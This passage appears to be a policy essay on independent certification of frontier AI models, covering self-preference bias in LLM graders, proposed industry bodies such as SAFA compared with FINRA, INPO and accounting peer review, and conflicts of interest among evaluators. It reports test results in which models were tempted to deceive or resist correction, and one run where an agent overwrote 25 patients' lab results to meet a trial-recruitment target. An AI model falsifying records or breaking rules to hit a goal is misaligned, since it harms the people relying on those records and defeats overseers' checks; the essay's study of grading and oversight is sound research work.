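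GPT-5's few bugs might simply have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, the ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and was zero in the easiest group. The ratio also exaggerates the practical effect, because GPT-5 made so few mistakes about other models' code that even a modest error rate on its own code produces a large ratio.

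The effect on overall scores was smaller. On HealthBench, a medical test with 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, GPT-5 favoured itself by about four points out of 100 relative to a panel of five models. A small Gemma model favoured itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong favouritism. Graders were more biased on criteria describing a fault than on those describing a merit. This is a concern for safety tests, whose criteria mostly describe faults.

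### When a rival has learned from the grader

A grader may also favour a competitor's model that learned from its output. Developers often train models on text written by another model, and the student model picks up some of its teacher's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) give that name to the inflated scores a student gets when its teacher, or a model related to the teacher, does the grading.

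Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. These students competed against each other, and their teachers graded the contests. A leakage score of 20% would mean, for example, that a student won 60% of its contests when its own teacher graded and 40% when the other student's teacher did. For one small model, the leakage scores for the students trained on GPT-4o and Gemini answers depended on how the teacher and grader were related.

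| Relation between the teacher and the grader | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the grader | 19–22% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Where leakage occurred, it grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and the researchers found no safe threshold. The graders could not recognise their students' answers better than chance, so hiding the models' names would not have prevented it. A simple text classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the graders were responding to traces of style they could not identify.

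A grader's bias can favor some developers over others for unexpected reasons. A start-up that trained its model on GPT output could get better marks from a GPT grader than an equally safe start-up that wrote its own training data. The certifier could not easily correct for this, because most developers do not disclose what they trained on.

### Favouritism in safety tests

Measured favouritism has been smaller in tests of safety and honesty than in some tests of medicine and programming. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) put 24 models through 904 scenarios that tempted them to deceive people, cause harm or resist correction. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the results from 1 to 5, and two Claude models came first. It scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than the others, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini graders gave them similar leads of 0.39 and 0.35 points. Relative to those two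 graders, Claude's self-preference was about −0.03 points, or effectively zero.

People also scored fifty of the transcripts, and their scores gave further support, correlating with Claude's at 0.84. But the faults that Claude identified and those that most human raters identified agreed at only 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement doesn't necessarily make a ranking wrong, but it is a problem for a certifier, which has to tell a developer what to fix when it refuses a model.

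*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to reach a target. Models from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google graded the runs, and the researchers used the median score, excluding each grader's verdicts on itself. The three competing graders found that Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs. Including the self-verdicts would have changed six of 318 classifications (1.9%) and no rankings. This is stronger evidence about the panel than about any one grader, since one generous score out of four seldom moves a median far.

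Another study, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), tested whether AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. Some did, but when the study tested the graders for the same bias, it found no statistically significant bias in the models of any of seven companies.

High overall agreement between graders can hide frequent disagreement about particular models. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 99.1% of 72,587 judgements about whether models' arguments failed. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was under test, the two graders disagreed on at least one point in 29.0% of cases, compared with 0.5% when GPT-5.4 was under test. The rate was just as high for Llama 3.3, which was not a grader, so the disagreement over Claude is not clear evidence of self-preference.

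A model's style can also cause grading errors, even when the grader doesn't favour any model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that a model may format its refusals differently from its other answers, which can distort safety scores. Claude's unfamiliar way of refusing may have contributed to the grading errors OpenAI found in its 2025 cross-test.

### A whole field with one grader

Errors matter more when everyone uses the same grader. Suppose three evaluators test a model independently, but all use the same grader, which misses 10% of dangerous replies. They will miss much the same 10%, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If they used three graders with unrelated errors, and investigated any reply that at least one of them flagged, they would miss only 0.1%. They would also have more false alarms. If each grader wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, at least one of the three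 will flag about 14%.

The developer that makes the grader has an extra advantage. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It can fix the faults Petri finds before release, so those that remain will tend to be ones Petri misses. A certifier that then used Petri to compare a Claude model with a rival's could find fewer faults in Claude even if the two were equally dangerous.

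Anthropic has taken steps to make Petri more neutral. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran 181 scenarios on every tested model, and grader models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored all 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well. The charts average the three graders' scores, so they don't show whether each grader favoured its own developer's models.

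Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had already used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research, now helps to develop it, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. A neutral owner can change the scenarios and rubric, but users still have to choose a grader. In the sample command in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, one Claude model questions a GPT model and another Claude model grades it. Users can change this, though many probably start with the example.

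### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to use several graders from different developers. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference without reducing accuracy, although some bias remained. The quality of the graders mattered more than the variety of developers. Another option is to take the lower of two graders' scores, so that neither grader can raise the score by itself. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

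A panel of graders still puts companies with no model on it at a disadvantage. Suppose the panel consists of models from three developers, and each adds six points to its own developer's score. After averaging, each of the three developers gains two points, and a start-up with no model on the panel gains none. Excluding each model's scores for its own developer removes this advantage, but then different panels grade different companies. If one developer's model is an unusually strict grader, for instance, that developer is the only company it doesn't grade.

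Panel members can also disagree a good deal. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three Chinese models graded the same transcripts. Their agreement ranged from 0.63 for harmful compliance to 0.75 for flattery, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Close agreement is better, but it could come from shared mistakes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) dealt with this by first choosing graders that matched human labels. The two it selected then ranked eight models in the same order.

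Changing how a single grader works has had mixed results. Li, Sun and colleagues tried several methods on answers that people had already compared, including some from models trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often the grader wrongly preferred those models' answers than wrongly rejected them.

| Method | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.8 |
| Different instructions | 18.3 |
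| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Correcting the scores with a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

Longer reasoning helped more in Chen and colleagues' tests, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that it reduces bias, and Pombal and colleagues saw no improvement on a test of following instructions. Gupta and colleagues found a different benefit when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to make choices in which one option was tied to the model itself. With more reasoning, it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge that option.

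Having people check a grader's verdicts is the most direct way to discover a bias, but the usual samples are too small. If a grader wrongly passes 10% of its own developer's unsafe replies and 5% of a rival's, people would have to check about 220 unsafe replies from each company before the difference reached two standard errors. If only one reply in ten were unsafe, they would have to read about 2,200 from each company. Samples of 40 or 50 transcripts can show that a grader broadly agrees with people, but they are unlikely to reveal that it favours its maker.

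Where the criteria are objective, having a program do the scoring avoids the problem. GPT-5's twentyfold bias arose even on criteria with definite answers, because a model judged whether the code met them. Programs can also score some safety tests. In one of Li, Fung and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to recruit at least 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file were eligible. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. A short program could detect this by comparing the files before and after, but a person or a model grader would still have to decide whether the agent had falsified the records deliberately or made an honest mistake.

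## When leading companies run the certifying body together

Several developers certifying jointly might be less biased than one developer judging its rivals, just as a panel of graders from different companies is less biased than a single grader. But competitors also share some interests, and a joint body gives them a way to act on those. Joint certification became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of three leading developers called for outside checks on frontier models and their companies began to plan a certifying body of their own.

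### An agency, an industry body or an international forum

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI set out their views within about five weeks of one another, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models before release and want the United States to lead, but they disagree about who should make the final decision.

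Amodei wants a federal agency like the FAA, with the power to block releases from its first day. Developers would have no formal say in its decisions, although the FAA itself eventually left most certification work to manufacturers.

Hassabis prefers a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under SEC oversight. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. Such bodies can investigate members, fine them and bar them from the market (Cato Institute, 2026), and most brokers need FINRA membership to operate.

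Hassabis published his plan on 14 July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of release in the United States, including for foreign and open-weight models. Most board members would be independent, and industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. The body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

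Hassabis wants the industry to pay because the body would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. This is a serious argument because the US government's own testing centre has so little money. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) writes that he himself proposed a similar body in April and that Google adopted the structure in June.

Altman proposes a US-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would put pressure on countries and companies by controlling access to frontier models and markets. Some of that pressure would depend on the developers, since they own the models.

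### How the plan lost its federal overseer

The Trump administration considered a version of Hassabis's idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop it and that the SEC would be the overseer. The White House drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

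Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of the year or early in 2027.

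SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports do not describe any enforcement powers. SAFA would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

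In late September, the working group had not yet decided whether SAFA would test models itself, how it would divide that work with the government's centre, or what the terms of membership would be. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably escape the first round of assessments but could come under SAFA's standards later, because SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier".

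The reported candidates for SAFA's leading posts included Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Two candidates for scientific adviser know the subject very well but have potential conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might seek SAFA certification as an auditor, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

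The White House accord of 29 September also relies on independent external auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. If SAFA ends up certifying those auditors, three of the audited companies will have founded the body that decides who is fit to audit them. Meta and xAI, which also signed the accord, would have reason to object, because their auditors might need approval from a body their competitors founded.

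### Lenient to members, strict with outsiders

When a single developer certifies its rivals' models, it may gain customers by failing them. In a joint body, each member also has to consider how the others will judge its own models, which can change its verdicts.

Suppose three companies run a certifier, and each has one borderline model a year. Being refused certification costs a model's maker $100 million. Each of the other two members gains $30 million of that, and companies outside the group gain the remaining $40 million. If the members refuse one another's borderline models, each loses $100 million on its own model and gains $60 million from the other two refusals, for a net loss of $40 million a year. If they pass one another's models instead, no member loses anything. A member could still gain $30 million by failing another member's model, but it would risk losing $100 million if that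 member did the same in return.

Outsiders have no such protection. If each member gains $25 million when the body refuses an outsider's borderline model, the members can refuse it without fear of retaliation, because the outsider has no vote. The members can therefore be too lenient with one another and too strict with newcomers without any agreement to do so. They can also disadvantage newcomers without refusing their models, by defining "frontier" to suit themselves or requiring tests that only a large company can afford.

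The example has left out accidents. Suppose each borderline model that the members pass has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs every member $2 billion, because customers lose trust in the whole industry and governments impose harsh new laws. Three such models a year would cost each member an expected $60 million, more than the $40 million it saves through leniency, so all three members would do better under strict rules. If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected cost drops to $30 million and leniency is more profitable again. How strict a joint body is therefore depends on how much its members suffer from one another's failures and how likely they think those failures are. Four older industry bodies give some idea of how this works in practice.

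### Brokers who ran their own market

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated stockbrokers and also owned Nasdaq, the electronic stock market it set up in 1971. Many of the firms it regulated were Nasdaq dealers, which made money from the spread, the difference between what they paid for a share and the higher price they sold it for.

Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest normal spread was 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in the *Journal of Finance* that quotes in odd eighths (one, three, five or seven eighths) were almost absent for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. With only even eighths in use, the spread could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would pay the dealers $250 instead of $125. Christie and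 Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. The next day, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths, and the spreads on those shares fell by nearly half.

The SEC investigated and published a severe report in August 1996. It found that the NASD had known of signs of the practice but failed to act, and that the dealers had too much influence over their regulator. The NASD had been more aggressive toward small firms that used its automatic trading system to profit from the dealers' slow quotes than toward the dealers themselves, favoring its powerful members much as in the example.

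Earlier in 1996, the NASD had begun to separate its regulatory arm from the market, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. In its settlement with the SEC, it also promised to fill at least half the seats on its boards with people from outside the industry, protect its regulatory staff's independence, and spend an extra $100 million on supervision over five years. It later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

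The SEC had formal oversight of the NASD all along, but that did not prevent the failure. Two academics were able to expose the practice because every quote was on record. Anyone who suspected that SAFA's members were passing one another's models too easily would have comparable data only if SAFA published its test results.

Separation has not ended complaints of leniency either. Kahn reports that a former FINRA enforcement chief thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigators, who may benefit from a harsh view of brokers, but it based its count on public records.

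### Accountants who reviewed one another

From the late 1970s until 2002, an American accounting firm with listed clients chose another firm every three years to review its quality controls and a sample of its audits. Two firms could not swap reviews, but only five firms were large enough to audit most multinational companies, so those five reviewed one another.

In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a peer review by Deloitte & Touche. Critics pointed out that no giant firm had ever failed one. Later that year, Congress ended peer review for auditors of listed companies and assigned their inspection to a new board overseen by the SEC.

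One case is a poor test, even one that looks as damning as the Andersen review. Reviewers sampled a firm's audits, and a firm with mostly sound work could still have a disastrous client. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox studied audit firms more broadly in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005) and found that firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones. Clients apparently learned something from the reviews, which would be hard to explain if the reviewers had merely exchanged favours.

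This is good evidence that competitors can sometimes judge one another credibly, but it mostly concerns smaller firms, because there were only five very large ones. A small firm had many possible reviewers and little reason to fear any one of them. Three AI developers that review one another every few months resemble the five very large firms much more than the small ones.

Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that clients did not seem to value inspection reports from the government's replacement board as a guide to audit quality. The board gives no overall grade, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm addresses them within a year. Customers can therefore learn less from an independent inspector that publishes little than from a conflicted reviewer that publishes a verdict.

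### Nuclear operators with a shared fate

The best case for industry bodies is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities set it up in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they expected another accident anywhere to threaten all of them. INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating, which the chief executives of the other utilities learn.

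The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more to insure. American law also requires every reactor's operator to contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. That contribution can now exceed $100 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial stake in the safety of the others' plants, as the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests.

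These utilities had little to gain from giving one another's plants poor evaluations. Most of them were local monopolies in INPO's early decades, so a shutdown in Pennsylvania brought no new customers to a utility in Georgia. An engineer on loan could also take home good ideas from another utility's plant without harming that utility.

Even so, persuasion sometimes worked only after the government had used its power to close a plant. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its top managers were to blame, and the chief executive and the president soon left.

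American reactors became far more reliable in INPO's first decades, going from less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some credit, though the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. But neither INPO nor the NRC noticed in time that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the hole in 2002, only a thin steel lining was still holding back the coolant.

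### A chemical code without penalties

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical makers' association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections, and the association did not expel members who ignored the codes.

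Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic emissions that American factories have to report to the government. Members did not improve faster than chemical companies that had not joined, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required.

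In a later study, published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. In a companion paper, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about two thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner and embarrasses the whole industry, while slow emissions rarely make the news. If AI developers behave similarly, a joint body might work hard to prevent spectacular failures but neglect harms that build up quietly.

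The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, which suggests that it no longer thought promises were enough.

### The dispute over a FINRA for AI

Supporters of an industry body argue that a government agency would be too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) observes that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking, although the Examiner had published an argument for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. An industry body can change a test in weeks and pay enough to hire people who might otherwise work for a developer.

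They also have a political argument. Gadinis (2026) points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since a Supreme Court decision in June, the President can dismiss the head of almost any federal agency. An AI regulator could then favour companies that please the White House and punish the others. This is a strong objection to assuming that public certifiers are neutral. The same objection applies to an industry body that reports to an official the President can dismiss.

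Gadinis, however, does not want developers to run the body. He prefers the path that international accounting standards took. From 1973, the profession's own associations wrote these standards through a committee he calls "a club". The SEC would not recognise the committee's rules until the committee reformed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control.

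Some critics think a joint body would mainly protect its founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He does not object to guardrails but asks who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reports. Cohere competes with all three founders, so Gomez has an interest in resisting their rules, but unfair rules would also hurt companies like his. Joint standard-setting without active government supervision also exposes the founders to antitrust claims.

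Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs a safety non-profit, said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory, Kahn reports. He also called for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

A FINRA-like body also faces a legal obstacle. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The objection is that a private body should not punish people with the force of law unless public officials control it. A federal appeals court accepted part of this objection in 2024, ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC reviewed the decision. SAFA would avoid the problem by having no legal power, but then it could not stop a company that ignored it.

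Other governments may not trust the body either. A Lawfare podcast discussed whether America's allies would accept an American, industry-funded organisation as an international standard-setter. Kahn notes that a rule about what companies may sell in the United States would not apply to a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

### Which conditions made the difference

| Body | Did members suffer from one another's failures? | Did they compete for the same customers? | Who could act if the body did not? | Result |
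|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASD | Little, since wide spreads paid all the dealers | Yes | The SEC, which acted late | Failed until it separated its roles |
| Accounting peer review | Somewhat | Yes | The SEC | Informative about smaller firms, but passed Andersen |
| INPO | A great deal | Hardly | The NRC and the insurer | Large improvement, with some serious misses |
| Responsible Care | Mostly after visible accidents | Often | The government on legal limits, nobody on the codes | Fewer accidents but more pollution |

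Four cases cannot show how much each condition mattered, especially as INPO had all of them in its favour. But expertise does not explain why some bodies succeeded and others failed, because all four had plenty of it. Government oversight was not enough either, since the SEC oversaw both the NASD and the accountants. The NRC differed from the SEC in that it had its own inspectors at the plants and was ready to close one.

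Penalties seem to matter most where members can hide their failures. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no penalties, and it did well on accidents but not on emissions. Members of INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, faced higher insurance premiums for poor work even when nothing had gone wrong.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers could all face harsh laws if one company's model caused a disaster. This gives SAFA's founders a reason to be strict with one another. But they compete for the same customers, no insurer bases their premiums on SAFA's verdicts, and the plan reported in September included no outside authority that could act if SAFA did not.

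The last of these could change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the September accord legal force. If the accord gained legal force, the government would have to decide whose auditors to recognise. It could refuse to recognise SAFA's auditors until the founders gave up control, as the SEC did with the accountants' club.

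## Separating ownership, appointment and payment

A developer that gives up its seats on a certifier's board can still influence the certifier, for instance by deciding whether to rehire it or by providing most of its revenue. Product safety laws tend to have strict rules about who owns the certifier but looser ones about who appoints and pays it. The manufacturer usually does both, much as issuers choose and pay credit rating agencies.

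### Who may own the certifier

The European Union's AI Act has one of the clearest bans on companies certifying their competitors' systems. Article 31 covers notified bodies, the organisations that European governments authorise to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and "any competitors of the provider". Its managers and assessors may not help design or market high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement.

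This rule has a narrow scope. "High-risk" refers to uses such as screening job applicants or recognising faces, and the Act lets the providers of most such systems do the assessment themselves. They need a notified body mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already required an outside check. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter that does not use notified bodies. Article 31 would therefore stop OpenAI from owning the body that assesses a rival's face-recognition system, but not from owning a firm that tests the rival's frontier model.

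The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems start later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to as late as December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how qualified and independent such assessors should be.

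In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories under 29 CFR 1910.7 to test equipment used at work, such as electrical devices. A laboratory must be "completely independent" of employers who have to use the tested equipment and of any manufacturers or vendors of the equipment being tested. The regulation does not mention competitors, but a rival that makes the same kind of equipment would seem to count as a manufacturer.

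Manufacturers still choose and pay these laboratories, and European providers can usually choose their notified body. This may be tolerable for electrical equipment, because a careless laboratory's mistakes soon cause shocks and fires that people can trace. The record of ship classification suggests that a careless certifier of AI models could go much longer without an obvious failure.

### AEF-1 and the rival's stake

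The closest thing to an ownership rule for frontier evaluation is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, and dates the standard to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also disclose other potential conflicts of interest, including any shares that the company's competitors hold in the evaluator.

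Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this leaves a large gap. OpenAI could control the firm that assesses Anthropic, and Anthropic the firm that assesses OpenAI, without breaking the rule on control. The evaluators would only have to disclose the competitors' stakes, and disclosure can make biased advice worse, as the coin-jar experiments showed.

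Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with much deeper access than usual. If Anthropic still holds its shares, it owns part of a firm that examines its main rival.

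The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, and nobody has pointed to a biased finding. OpenAI also chose Goodfire, presumably knowing about the investment, so it cannot have been very worried about unfair treatment. But OpenAI can protect only its own interests. The public also needs to know whether an evaluator that depends on one developer for capital and on another for access would publish unfavorable findings about either. An investor may also have a right to information about the evaluator's business, so the evaluator would have to keep its findings about unreleased models out of what it shares with investors.

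The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more than AEF-1 does. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and calls for embedded evaluators that are not "owned or governed by frontier AI companies" and have no other significant business with them. This wording covers rivals as well as the company under test. However, the letter does not specify what percentage stake counts as ownership, and a small one like Anthropic's would probably be allowed. The EU rule for ships has a similar gap because it bars only control.

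Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that an evaluator hold no shares in the company it evaluates. Anthropic named METR, the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators. Accenture may not satisfy the letter's condition about other business, because it sells services based on Anthropic's Claude models under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. Accenture has the staff to expand quickly into a new field, but it could lose consulting work if a severe finding discouraged businesses from using Claude.

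A certification law could copy the principle of Article 31 and bar all frontier developers from holding shares or board seats in a certifier. The ban would probably do little harm, since certifiers can raise money from investors who do not build frontier models. Regulators would also not have to decide how small a stake is harmless.

### When developers buy the testing tools

Developers have also moved to buy companies that make evaluation tools, or hired their staff. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose open-source software lets businesses attack their own AI applications to find weaknesses. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, which had sold software for managing prompts and evaluating models.

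Such purchases can improve safety, because a developer that owns a good testing tool can use it earlier and more often. Promptfoo's users can inspect its open-source code, so a change that favoured OpenAI's models would be risky to make and fairly easy to find. Neglect is harder to detect, because if OpenAI, the new owner, updates the tests for its own products first and for competitors' products months later, competitors will get less reliable results in the meantime. Anthropic avoided this problem with Petri by handing it to an independent non-profit.

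In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion. Scale sold training data to several leading developers and also published rankings of their models. Earlier that year, the US government's testing centre had chosen it as an outside evaluator. Meta's shares carried no votes, but Google and OpenAI both reduced their work with Scale after the deal, according to press reports. The data a developer orders can reveal what it plans to build, so they had reason to worry about their secrets. Scale therefore lost business over a competitor's ownership without any rule requiring it. But Google and OpenAI were protecting themselves as customers, and a small developer that needs a certificate before it can sell its model would find it harder to leave.

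### Ties through staff and donors

An evaluator that no developer owns may still employ people who hope to work for one. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators recruit from AI companies, whose former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time. These recruits may then have to judge a company in which much of their savings is invested. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, AEF-1 gives strong guidance that anyone who holds shares directly in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in the evaluation.

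AEF-1's checklist is weaker on employment conflicts, because its only question about them is whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job with the company. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, and apparently disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report. Another METR evaluator had recently left OpenAI before contributing to a report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not show this.

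Scientific journals require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships too, but adds a waiting period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. The wait before joining a developer matters because an auditor who expects a job offer has a reason to be lenient. The paper also proposes standardising the terms of audits so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

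Donations can create a less direct tie. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces the forum's members to a small group of charities, many of them connected with effective altruism. This movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about dangerous AI. Some of the charities' billionaire donors have also invested in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded the organisations that assessed those companies.

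The comparison has some force, but it does not show which direction the bias would take. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer gentle findings about the company, while a donor who thinks AI could destroy humanity might reward alarming ones, and one person can have both motives. People who design audits also have such ties. The institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing* has raised money from employees of leading AI companies and from an AI insurer, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The institute's director, Miles Brundage, sees the employees as insiders who want more accountability. Refusing all such donations would leave an evaluator more dependent on fees.

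Evaluators disagree about whether to charge the developers they evaluate. METR relies on donations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging a fair market price until a better funding arrangement exists. Apollo refuses payment that depends on its findings, takes no investments or separate grants from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest from the work. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but the developer can still decline to hire Apollo again.

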